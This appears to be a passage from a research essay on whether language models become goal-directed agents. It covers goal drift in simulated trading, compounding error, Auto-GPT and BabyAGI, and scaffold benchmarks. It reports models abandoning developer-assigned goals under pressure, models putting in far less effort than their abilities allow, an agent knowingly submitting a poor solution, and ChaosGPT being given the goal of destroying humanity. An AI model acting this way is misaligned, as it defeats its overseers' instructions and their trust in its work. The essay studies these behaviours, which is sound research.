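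That run reads very much like the log of a person cutting corners, which fits the role-play account. The prompt also affected effort as expected. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it did far worse than its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Since all the models had the same prompts, some of the difference in effort must come from the models themselves.

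Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models during post-training to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. A low score could then mean that a model has a second aim rather than none. The scores are also reliable only if the model sees how the parts of a task fit together. For the tasks with two towers, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

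*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mixed results from altering an agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required intermediate goals, which suggests it was doing more than following a memorised routine. However, irrelevant cues that resembled goals influenced its behaviour.

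### Does an agent keep its goal?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether additional text can draw a model away from its assigned goal. They had each of four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the model towards the other goal, but never explicitly told it to switch. If the model put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

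When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, scoring above 0.9. When the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the model should ignore emissions completely, drift nearly disappeared.

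The high scores therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted a loose instruction. A human manager told to maximise profits might also give in if the fund's stakeholders kept protesting. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into their assistants. This suggests that the models had some aims that did not come from the system prompt.

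In a harder test, the system prompt told the model to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and to switch to cutting emissions once it met a condition, such as reaching a certain fund size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

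To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings. The model drifted more as the number of random strings increased, as if it were continuing the pattern. We would expect this of a text predictor, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

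Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models and a more explicit system prompt. Under pressure alone, GPT-4o mini still drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and the other newer models stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had each newer model take over at the end of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

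All the models took over from the same GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have given different results. The results also varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told models to put insured patients first, while the pressure was to put the sickest first, and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after the equivalent takeover. Even so, the stock-trading results show that a model that sticks to a goal well when continuing its own log can abandon it when continuing another model's.

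Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning showed a strong ability to switch. The models that switched did not retain their first goal, which is what we would expect if the goal was in the prompt. Those that carried on seem to have been influenced more by the record of their past behaviour than by the new instruction, although they may not have detected the edit.

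### What this leaves unknown about base models

The models in the studies by Everitt, Arike and Menon and their colleagues had all gone through post-training. The results therefore show that a system built on a text predictor can keep an assigned goal over a very long context, but not how much of this ability comes from prediction. Post-training may have helped by teaching models to obey the system prompt, but obedience isn't the whole explanation. When Menon and colleagues gave models a system prompt and a user message with opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it drifted readily in the takeover test. Post-training may also have made some goals harder to keep by giving the models competing aims.

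The ReAct experiments with PaLM on household tasks show that a base model can stick to a goal through a short task when the examples in its prompt show someone doing so. If janus is right, the model should keep the goal for as long as the log looks like the work of someone pursuing it, and an early lapse should make further lapses more likely. Running the stock-trading simulation on the base and post-trained versions of the same open model would test this.

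## What goes wrong when a predictor's own actions become its input?

During pretraining, a model's input is always text that somebody else wrote. When the model runs in a loop, a growing share of its input is its own output and the results of its actions. Critics of the third premise warn that small mistakes can lead to situations the training text doesn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. They also warn that the model can treat its own guesses as information about the world.

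### Learning to drive from good drivers

Behavioural cloning trains a system to imitate an expert by treating every recorded decision as a separate example. A program that steers a car, for instance, learns from pairs of camera images and steering angles. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning, in which the action is a token and the situation is the text so far.

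Good drivers rarely leave the road, so a program trained on their driving has few images of a car drifting towards the verge in its training data. If the program steers slightly wrong and the car starts to drift, its next decision is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

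We can see where the square comes from by supposing, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) does, that the system is completely lost after its first mistake. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step before that, and T the number of steps. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives

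expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) ≈ εT²/2

as long as εT is small. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a run of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average, and a run of 200 loses 18.8. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Some real problems do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that closely resembles language modelling. In it, a predictor errs with probability ε when its input contains the correct previous output. When ε is 0.001, the paper's formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps once the predictor runs on its own outputs.

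### Practising on one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first trains on the expert's runs. Then it drives by itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. The researchers add these corrections to the data, retrain the program and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include examples of how to steer back from the verge. DAgger worked better than earlier methods in the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

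With enough rounds, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the expert can't recover, as when the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic in T again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no method does better than quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training.

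*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) says interactive methods help because the learner trains on the situations it will meet in use. Pretraining on text has no such stage, so what the model learns about recovery has to come from people who happened to write about their own mistakes. A prompt can add a little information about recovery, as the failed actions in GPT-4's examples did in tests by Verma and colleagues.

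The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a more favourable result that starts from the amount of training data. If a model can represent the true distribution of the text exactly, the text it generates approaches the quality of the original as training data increases, and the guarantee is no weaker for long texts than for short ones. This is possible because the losses on the tokens of a text add up to −log of the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A model that scores well on that total is close to the true distribution over whole texts, so its errors have little room to compound.

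Real models can't represent everything on the internet exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in such cases, next-token training may produce a model whose error grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if a nearly perfect model was available. Every training objective that adds up per-token losses has this weakness. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but for the simplified models the researchers study, doing much better appears to take an impractical amount of computation.

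This gives some support to the idea that strength matters, because better models have a smaller error for the growth to multiply. But the favourable result only covers texts that start the way the training texts do, and an agent's log, with its tool commands and error messages, may not start that way.

### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the objection most bluntly. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

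P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In September 2025 he again told an audience at New York University that auto-regressive LLMs were doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The usual illustration of compounding errors, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) repeats, is that an error rate of 1% per token leaves a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time. At that rate, a 1,000-token program would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Models routinely write working programs of that length, so either the error rate is far below 1% or most errors don't ruin the answer. The calculation is more plausible for agents if it counts actions instead of tokens. An agent that gets 99% of its actions right would then finish a 100-action task 37% of the time.

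The algebra of the error-compounding argument is correct, as Miranda (2026) says in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but its assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them are doubtful. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the model might correct itself.

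Recovery changes the numbers a great deal. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, and the repairs cost nothing, the formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With e at 1%, the chance of success is:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

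Repairing nine errors in ten lets the agent take ten times as many steps at the same success rate. Success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, so LeCun is right that a fixed rate of unrepaired errors eventually makes any agent fail. But that may happen only on tasks much longer than any people want done. Whether an error can be repaired also depends on the kind of action, since an agent can rewrite a faulty line of code but can't unsend an email.

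Dropping independence can also help. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* makes a similar point about single texts. It proposes that most tokens are nearly certain from their context, and that errors gather at a small number of key tokens, k out of n:

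P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates at the key tokens and at the others. If a text of 1,000 tokens has ten key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are almost never wrong, the whole text is correct about 90% of the time. Whether longer texts stay accurate depends on how fast the number of key tokens, k, grows with the length of the text, n. If k grows in proportion to n, accuracy still declines exponentially, but more slowly.

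Errors can also make later errors more likely, which LeCun's formula leaves out. When Menon and colleagues gave other models the drifted log, several became more likely to make errors. A constant error rate e underestimates how often such models err.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tested a version of the formula on real agents. The research organisation METR had measured how agents' success on 170 tasks, mainly in software, declines as the tasks take people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. An agent then has a half-life h, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

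P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It also predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%, and that the length for 99% is about one seventieth of the length for 50%. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers the difference from 0.32 within the margin of error.

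Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Ord says that a constant failure rate would give a 6.25% success rate at 12 hours. But by his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, it would be only 0.4%, so the contrast is stronger than he states.

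He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer analysis that lets the failure rate change with the length of the task:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, instead of the 25% expected at a constant rate. It would do worse on short tasks, reaching 99% success only on those that take a person about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds at a constant rate. METR's own curve fits slightly better still, and it predicts 99% success on tasks about 20 times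 longer than the new curve does. Ord therefore calls estimates at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

These curves may not show what happens within a task, for a reason Ord mentioned in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, but the squaring rule gives 20% for two-hour tasks. Because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones, the agent's failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant within each task.

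Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Ord's can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether it does. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If the rate falls within a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so two one-hour successes are as hard as one success at a task longer than two hours. If the rate rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours.

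In METR's data, a leading model was typically about as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a task as in one run at a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising failure rate. None of the analyses Zhao counts as evidence showed a falling rate with any statistical confidence, but the evidence for a rising one is less solid. It was clearest for five models in METR's older data, and in the newer data it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. Zhao also makes assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. To settle this, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

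Repeated runs also tended to have the same outcome. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These agents mostly seem to fail at particular tasks, rather than slipping at random as LeCun's formula assumes. We can't learn much about pure imitation from these results, though, because post-training has shaped nearly all of the models people now use as agents.

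### Taking one's own guess for evidence

Even a predictor that makes no mistakes on its training text can go wrong when its own outputs become its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) begins with an imagined fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says it's tacos, not cheeseburgers. The chatbot agrees, but offers cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. According to the paper, such a system picks a likely sentence at random and then treats it as evidence about the menu.

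They explain the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Experts who know where the prize is always open the box that contains it, which is the left box in half of their transcripts and the right box in the other half. A predictor trained on these transcripts learns that experts open each box half the time and find the prize in whichever one they open. Both predictions are as accurate as possible, so more transcripts wouldn't improve them.

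Now the predictor has to choose a box itself, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks left with a probability of one half, and so far nothing is wrong. But with "left" in its input, it predicts the prize with certainty. Bayes' rule gives this result because experts open the left box whenever the prize is there and never otherwise:

P(prize is left | "left") = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

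The true chance is still one half, because this time a random draw made the choice instead of an expert. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

The calculation conditions on the action. It looks at all the transcripts in which somebody opened the left box and asks how often the prize was there. An agent needs to know what happens if it opens the left box regardless of where the prize is. Researchers who study causality write this as do("left"):

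P(prize is left | do("left")) = P(prize is left) = ½

If a neighbour who has heard the forecast leaves with an umbrella, we can infer that rain is likely, but we learn nothing about the weather by taking an umbrella ourselves after tossing a coin. The forecast is a hidden cause of the neighbour's choice, just as the position of the prize is a hidden cause of the expert's, and the inference works only when the hidden cause influences the choice.

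The delusion gets worse as the experts become more skilful. If they open the correct box 60% of the time, the predictor becomes 60% confident, without evidence, that left is correct after choosing it. If they never err, it becomes 100% confident. Something similar could happen to a coding agent. Programmers usually write "the bug is in the parser" after they have looked, so in their text the sentence is good evidence that the bug is there. When a model writes it as a guess, the most likely continuation is still a fix to the parser.

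### What feedback and training can repair

The sampling itself does no harm, according to Ortega and colleagues. Choosing an action this way means guessing where the prize is and doing what an expert would do if the guess were true, which is a reasonable way to explore. Under broad conditions, an agent that treats its past actions as choices, and learns only from their effects, gets closer to the expert's behaviour over time. For example, if it opens the left box and sees the frog, it goes to the right one.

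Clear feedback can correct a deluded agent too, because seeing a frog in the left box outweighs any earlier belief. Weak feedback takes longer. Suppose experts name the correct box 95% of the time, and the model names the left box but can't open it. It then receives several hints, each with an 80% chance of being correct, that all point to the box on the right. After one hint, an agent that ignored its own guess would put the chance of the prize being on the left at 20%. The deluded predictor still puts it at 83%, and needs three hints before it clearly favours the box on the right. An agent that can run its program and read the error message is therefore much better protected than one that has to rely on its own opinion of its work.

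The delusion also disappears if the prompt contains everything the expert knew. If the prompt includes a note that the prize is on the left, the choice follows from the note and adds no false information. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough to reveal which task the expert was doing. A loop like ReAct probably benefits from this, since its examples record both what the character saw and why it acted, while ordinary text often omits the author's reasons.

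Telling the predictor that it will succeed doesn't work as a general remedy. *Shaking the foundations* warns that conditioning on a desired result creates the same delusion, because the prompt's writer chose the result rather than observing it. Given a story about somebody who won the lottery, a predictor can reasonably infer that the person bought a ticket with the right numbers. Writing "I will win the lottery" in an agent's prompt makes the agent likely to buy a ticket, but that ticket is no more likely to win than any other.

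The more direct remedy is to train the model on its own actions. If the predictor opens boxes itself during training and is scored on its predictions of what it finds, it will see a frog half the time and learn that its own "left" is not a reliable sign of what the box contains. To learn this, it must be able to tell its own actions from an expert's, and internet text doesn't mark that distinction. Ortega and colleagues show that a system can learn to treat actions as choices if its error signal is counterfactual, which in effect means that the signal reflects what an expert would have done at that point. DAgger's corrections provide such a signal. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own actions, but it achieves the same result with rewards instead of expert corrections.

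### Missing skill or missing practice?

The objections show that copying experts is a poor way to act when the expert knew more than the model does, or when the model's mistakes lead it into situations the expert never faced. Neither objection shows that a predictor lacks the competence to act. The predictor in the box example opens the right box every time if somebody tells it where the prize is, and a steering program that drifts off the road may steer well in the middle of it.

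The objection about compounding error still leaves a gap in the argument. Recovering from one's own mistakes is part of an agent's competence, and a model may not learn to do it well from text that seldom shows people recovering. If later training has to supply this ability, then the strongest sense of "cheap", in which an agent needs no competence beyond prediction, is false for long tasks even if it holds for short ones. Experiments can measure how much reinforcement learning improves recovery, but we can't derive this from the bounds. A base model that errs at 5% of its steps and never recovers will finish 77% of tasks with five steps but only 8% of tasks with fifty, so a simple loop could do well in a short demonstration and still be useless for work that takes an afternoon.

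## Did simple loops around language models produce working agents?

In the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, many people put a language model in a loop and gave it a goal. The two programs that started the trend, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, were close to what the 2022 argument described. Each combined a strong text predictor with a prompt and some ordinary code, with no extra training for the job. If the third and fourth premises are true, and a loop turns competence into action with little further work, programs like these should have worked.

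### A few days' work

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, describes how Auto-GPT and BabyAGI began. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor who was not a software developer, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and tried to automate the whole company. He realised that his program would work better as a general task manager, which became BabyAGI. The published code was 140 lines long, including 35 that were blank or comments. Seth Herd says in an April 2023 LessWrong post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, that BabyAGI took about three days and that GPT-4 wrote all the code.

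BabyAGI's loop has three steps, which KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) calls execution, creation and prioritisation. The user supplies an objective and a first task. In separate prompts, the program asks the model to carry out the task, suggest new ones, and put the list in a better order. It then repeats these steps with the next task.

According to Kahn, the original version didn't execute its responses. If the task was to find ten bakeries without a website, the model could only write down ten names, and the next task might be to draft letters to those bakeries, whether or not they existed. Such a loop gets no outside observations, so every result is the model's own guess. Ortega and colleagues describe a predictor that becomes deluded in this situation. Other developers soon wrote versions that acted on the internet.

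The AI researcher Lilian Weng printed Auto-GPT's prompt in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, a survey from June 2023. The prompt lists 20 commands, including a Google search, writing to a file, running Python code and "Do Nothing", but contains no worked examples. The model has to answer in a rigid data format with fields for its reasoning, its plan, a criticism of itself and the next command. The prompt includes an instruction to save anything important to files, because the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. One command starts another GPT agent with its own prompt, so anyone could download something similar to the script that calls its own model in Veedrac's story from a year earlier.

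Simple loops around language models didn't get very far. Weng calls Auto-GPT a cool proof of concept with "quite a lot of reliability issues". Models of the time made formatting errors, sometimes refused instructions and struggled to change their plans after unexpected errors, and much of the code in such demonstrations only parsed the model's output. One of Herd's readers, who had tried both programs for several days, was surprised by how hard it was to get useful plans from them. Even with a list of blog posts to write, the model drifted off topic in a way it didn't in conversation. The reader concluded that a person's constant hints and corrections must matter more in a chat than they seem to.

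Somebody also gave a copy of Auto-GPT, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. A commenter who watched a video of it said that it meandered and made no progress towards the goal. Another commenter recalled, without remembering the source, a similar program that was given the goal of producing paperclips but identified the danger and began researching AI alignment instead. The commenter attributed this to GPT-4's safety training and to how often people on the internet mention paperclips and alignment together.

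### Confirmation or refutation?

Herd thought the important fact was how easy these programs were to build. He had expected that a model prompting itself could imitate some of the advantages of human thought, but not that GPT-4 would make it so easy. He granted that the programs were limited and error-prone, and presented his post as a prediction of near-future progress. One reader found it frightening that "garbage python code wrapped around an API" worked at all, and expected the big laboratories to do the same thing in a more principled way. The reader also thought people had been wrong to take comfort in the idea that a GPT is not an agent.

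A second commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way around the world, it would show that ability in almost any wrapper, because a capable enough model would compensate for the wrapper's faults. On this view, we can probably relax about a model that fails in the first crude loop, and if larger and larger models keep failing in the same way, the whole architecture is probably safe. The commenter thought GPT-4 was failing just as GPT-3 or GPT-2 would have.

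If a strong model needs little added to become an agent, as the original argument claims, a crude loop should be enough. Others replied that the details of the loop matter even when the model stays the same. One of them, who had spent a lot of time getting language models to run long games of *Dungeons & Dragons*, found that summarising the conversation whenever it outgrew the prompt worked much better than letting old text drop out. Having a second model prune the text after every turn was smoother still. Auto-GPT, in contrast, had just begun pasting up to 2,500 tokens of loosely related text from its own past into the prompt, which could easily drown out the instructions.

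Another reply was that Auto-GPT would work much better with a model trained for such a loop, just as ChatGPT was a better chatbot than the underlying GPT-3 model. Someone added seven months later that this had turned out to be true. The reply defends loops, but it weakens the strongest form of the argument because it relies on extra training to make them work well.

### The first measurements

*WebArena* (2023) introduced 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and a site for software projects. The agent gets a request in ordinary English and has to fulfil it by operating the site, and a program then checks the outcome. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

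*GAIA* (2023) consists of 466 questions that have short answers but take some research. One asks for the city where somebody eventually deposited the Vietnamese specimens described by Kuznetzov in Nedoshivina's 2010 paper. As *AIOS* (2024) explains, Level 1 questions take up to five steps and few tools, Level 2 questions take five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions take long sequences. Auto-GPT was among the systems tested, which makes this the most direct early comparison of a model with and without a loop. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists these scores:

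| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

The loop helped a little on the shortest questions and not at all on the longer ones. The score at Level 2 was lower with the loop, but only by about one question in 80, which doesn't show that the loop did harm. GPT-4 did much better with plugins, but a person had picked suitable ones for each question, and that choice helped more than Auto-GPT's loop did.

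The third benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 problems taken from issues reported in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the code and a description of the issue, and has to edit the code to resolve it. There is no measured human score, but each issue comes with the change that a human programmer made. The best model, Claude 2, solved 45 issues (1.96%). This result is little evidence about loops, because Claude 2 had to write its solution in a single reply from a selection of files and could not run anything.

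In 2023, simple loops mostly failed to produce working agents, and people who expected to build a useful one from that year's models with a weekend of programming were wrong. GPT-4 was easily the strongest predictor available to the public, but in a loop it completed less than a fifth as many web tasks as people did.

### The same tests later

Scores on all three benchmarks have risen a great deal, although each has problems that make the later figures hard to read.

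A table in *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena scores of 45.7% for an agent using GPT-4 Turbo and 53.0% for another using GPT-4o. The first score counts against the commenter's view that we could stop worrying about a model once a crude loop had failed. GPT-4 Turbo is a later version of GPT-4, so part of the rise from 14.41% may come from the model, but a threefold improvement within one family of models suggests that the first loops had left much of GPT-4's ability unused. More elaborate systems did not always score well. One that added tree search, the method at the centre of Leo Gao's 2020 proposal, reached only 19.2% with GPT-4o.

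The highest attainable score on the benchmark is also below 100%. *WebATLAS* (2025) reports that many of the original tasks can't be performed, and uses a cleaned set of 165 instead. It cites the human score of 78% as evidence, though some of the human failures may have been ordinary mistakes. Either way, an agent that scores 53% is less than 47 points below that maximum.

On GAIA, the best result listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 64.8%, for Claude Opus 4. The leaderboard uses the 165 questions whose answers are public, so a model could have seen some of the answers in training or found them on the web, which would inflate its score. The scoring can also lower results, because, as *AutoAgent* (2025) criticises, it matches text so strictly that a correct answer with an extra word can count as wrong. Several generations of models have followed since 2025, so the result is better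 read as a minimum than as the current state of the art.

Most later work on SWE-bench uses a subset called SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers chose its 500 problems after checking that each had a clear description and correct tests and could be solved. Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved 74% of them. This score isn't directly comparable to Claude 2's 1.96%, because the reviewers removed unfair problems and the newer model could run code. The issues and their solutions have also been public online for years, so they may appear in training data. But these factors alone are very unlikely to explain such a large increase.

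### Did the wrapper get thinner?

Gemini 3 Pro's result is more interesting for the argument than the percentage alone, because the scaffold was tiny. SWE-bench's *mini-swe-agent* describes a program with a core of about 100 lines of Python. The model acts only by writing commands for bash, the standard command line on Linux. It has no special tools, no separate planner and no memory apart from the growing log. Each command runs in a new shell, so changing directory in one has no effect on the next. The SWE-bench team calls this "just a simple ReAct agent loop" and uses it to compare models.

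The same group had built a more elaborate scaffold in 2024, with editing and search tools designed for language models. They now say much of it is unnecessary because the models have improved. Nakajima came to a similar view. He archived the original BabyAGI, and the description of his newer *BabyAGI* framework says that efforts to expand the original taught him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself".

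The agent has more to work with than its hundred lines of code, because bash gives the model access to decades of other people's software for searching, editing and testing. Programming also provides unusually clear feedback. A simple loop that does well at programming might therefore do much worse at a task like organising a conference.

METR has compared simple scaffolds with commercial ones on its own tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding products that their makers have optimised for their own models. In Claude Code, the main agent can start subordinate agents to search the code or plan the next steps. METR compared it with a plain ReAct loop, using Claude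 Opus 4.5 for both. When METR recalculated the two time horizons on many random resamples of the results, Claude Code had the longer one in 50.7% of them, so neither was clearly better.

METR ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, the commercial Codex and METR's own Triframe. Codex has the simpler structure, a plain loop with long instructions and a good file editor. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. If anything, GPT-5 did slightly better in Triframe. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the resamples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

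The scaffolds also led models to make mistakes in these runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, though no user was present. METR points out that people normally use both products interactively, and that its adaptation of them was rough. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens to test whether the budget had limited it, the result barely changed.

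Starace (2026) found larger differences in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He ran five recent models under three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA's first two levels, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another had the model write a complete plan before using any tools, and then carry it out. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. This held for GPT-5.5, where the best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 percentage points on the harder questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, the difference on those questions was 14 points, or 28 after he excluded runs spoiled by a software defect. The two structured scaffolds used fewer tools than the plain loop, but they recovered more often from errors partway through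 the harder questions.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the advantage of structured scaffolds. The plain loop had a web browser where the others had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money. Recent models normally plan in private reasoning before they act, so a scaffold that requires a written plan helps more when that reasoning is off. Even so, his results make it hard to claim that the scaffold no longer matters for strong models. He also cites an earlier estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort spent on eliciting its abilities and 62.2% with a lot.

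Working agents seem to need less code than they used to, at least for software tasks, but a badly chosen loop can still sometimes hurt performance a lot. In other cases the choice makes almost no difference. On GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists GPT-4.1 at 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another. Nobody seems able to predict whether the choice will matter for a new model.

### What a memory is worth

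The largest recent effect of a scaffold comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to experiment to learn the controls and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, not just on how many games it wins. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model in two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before each action.

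| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

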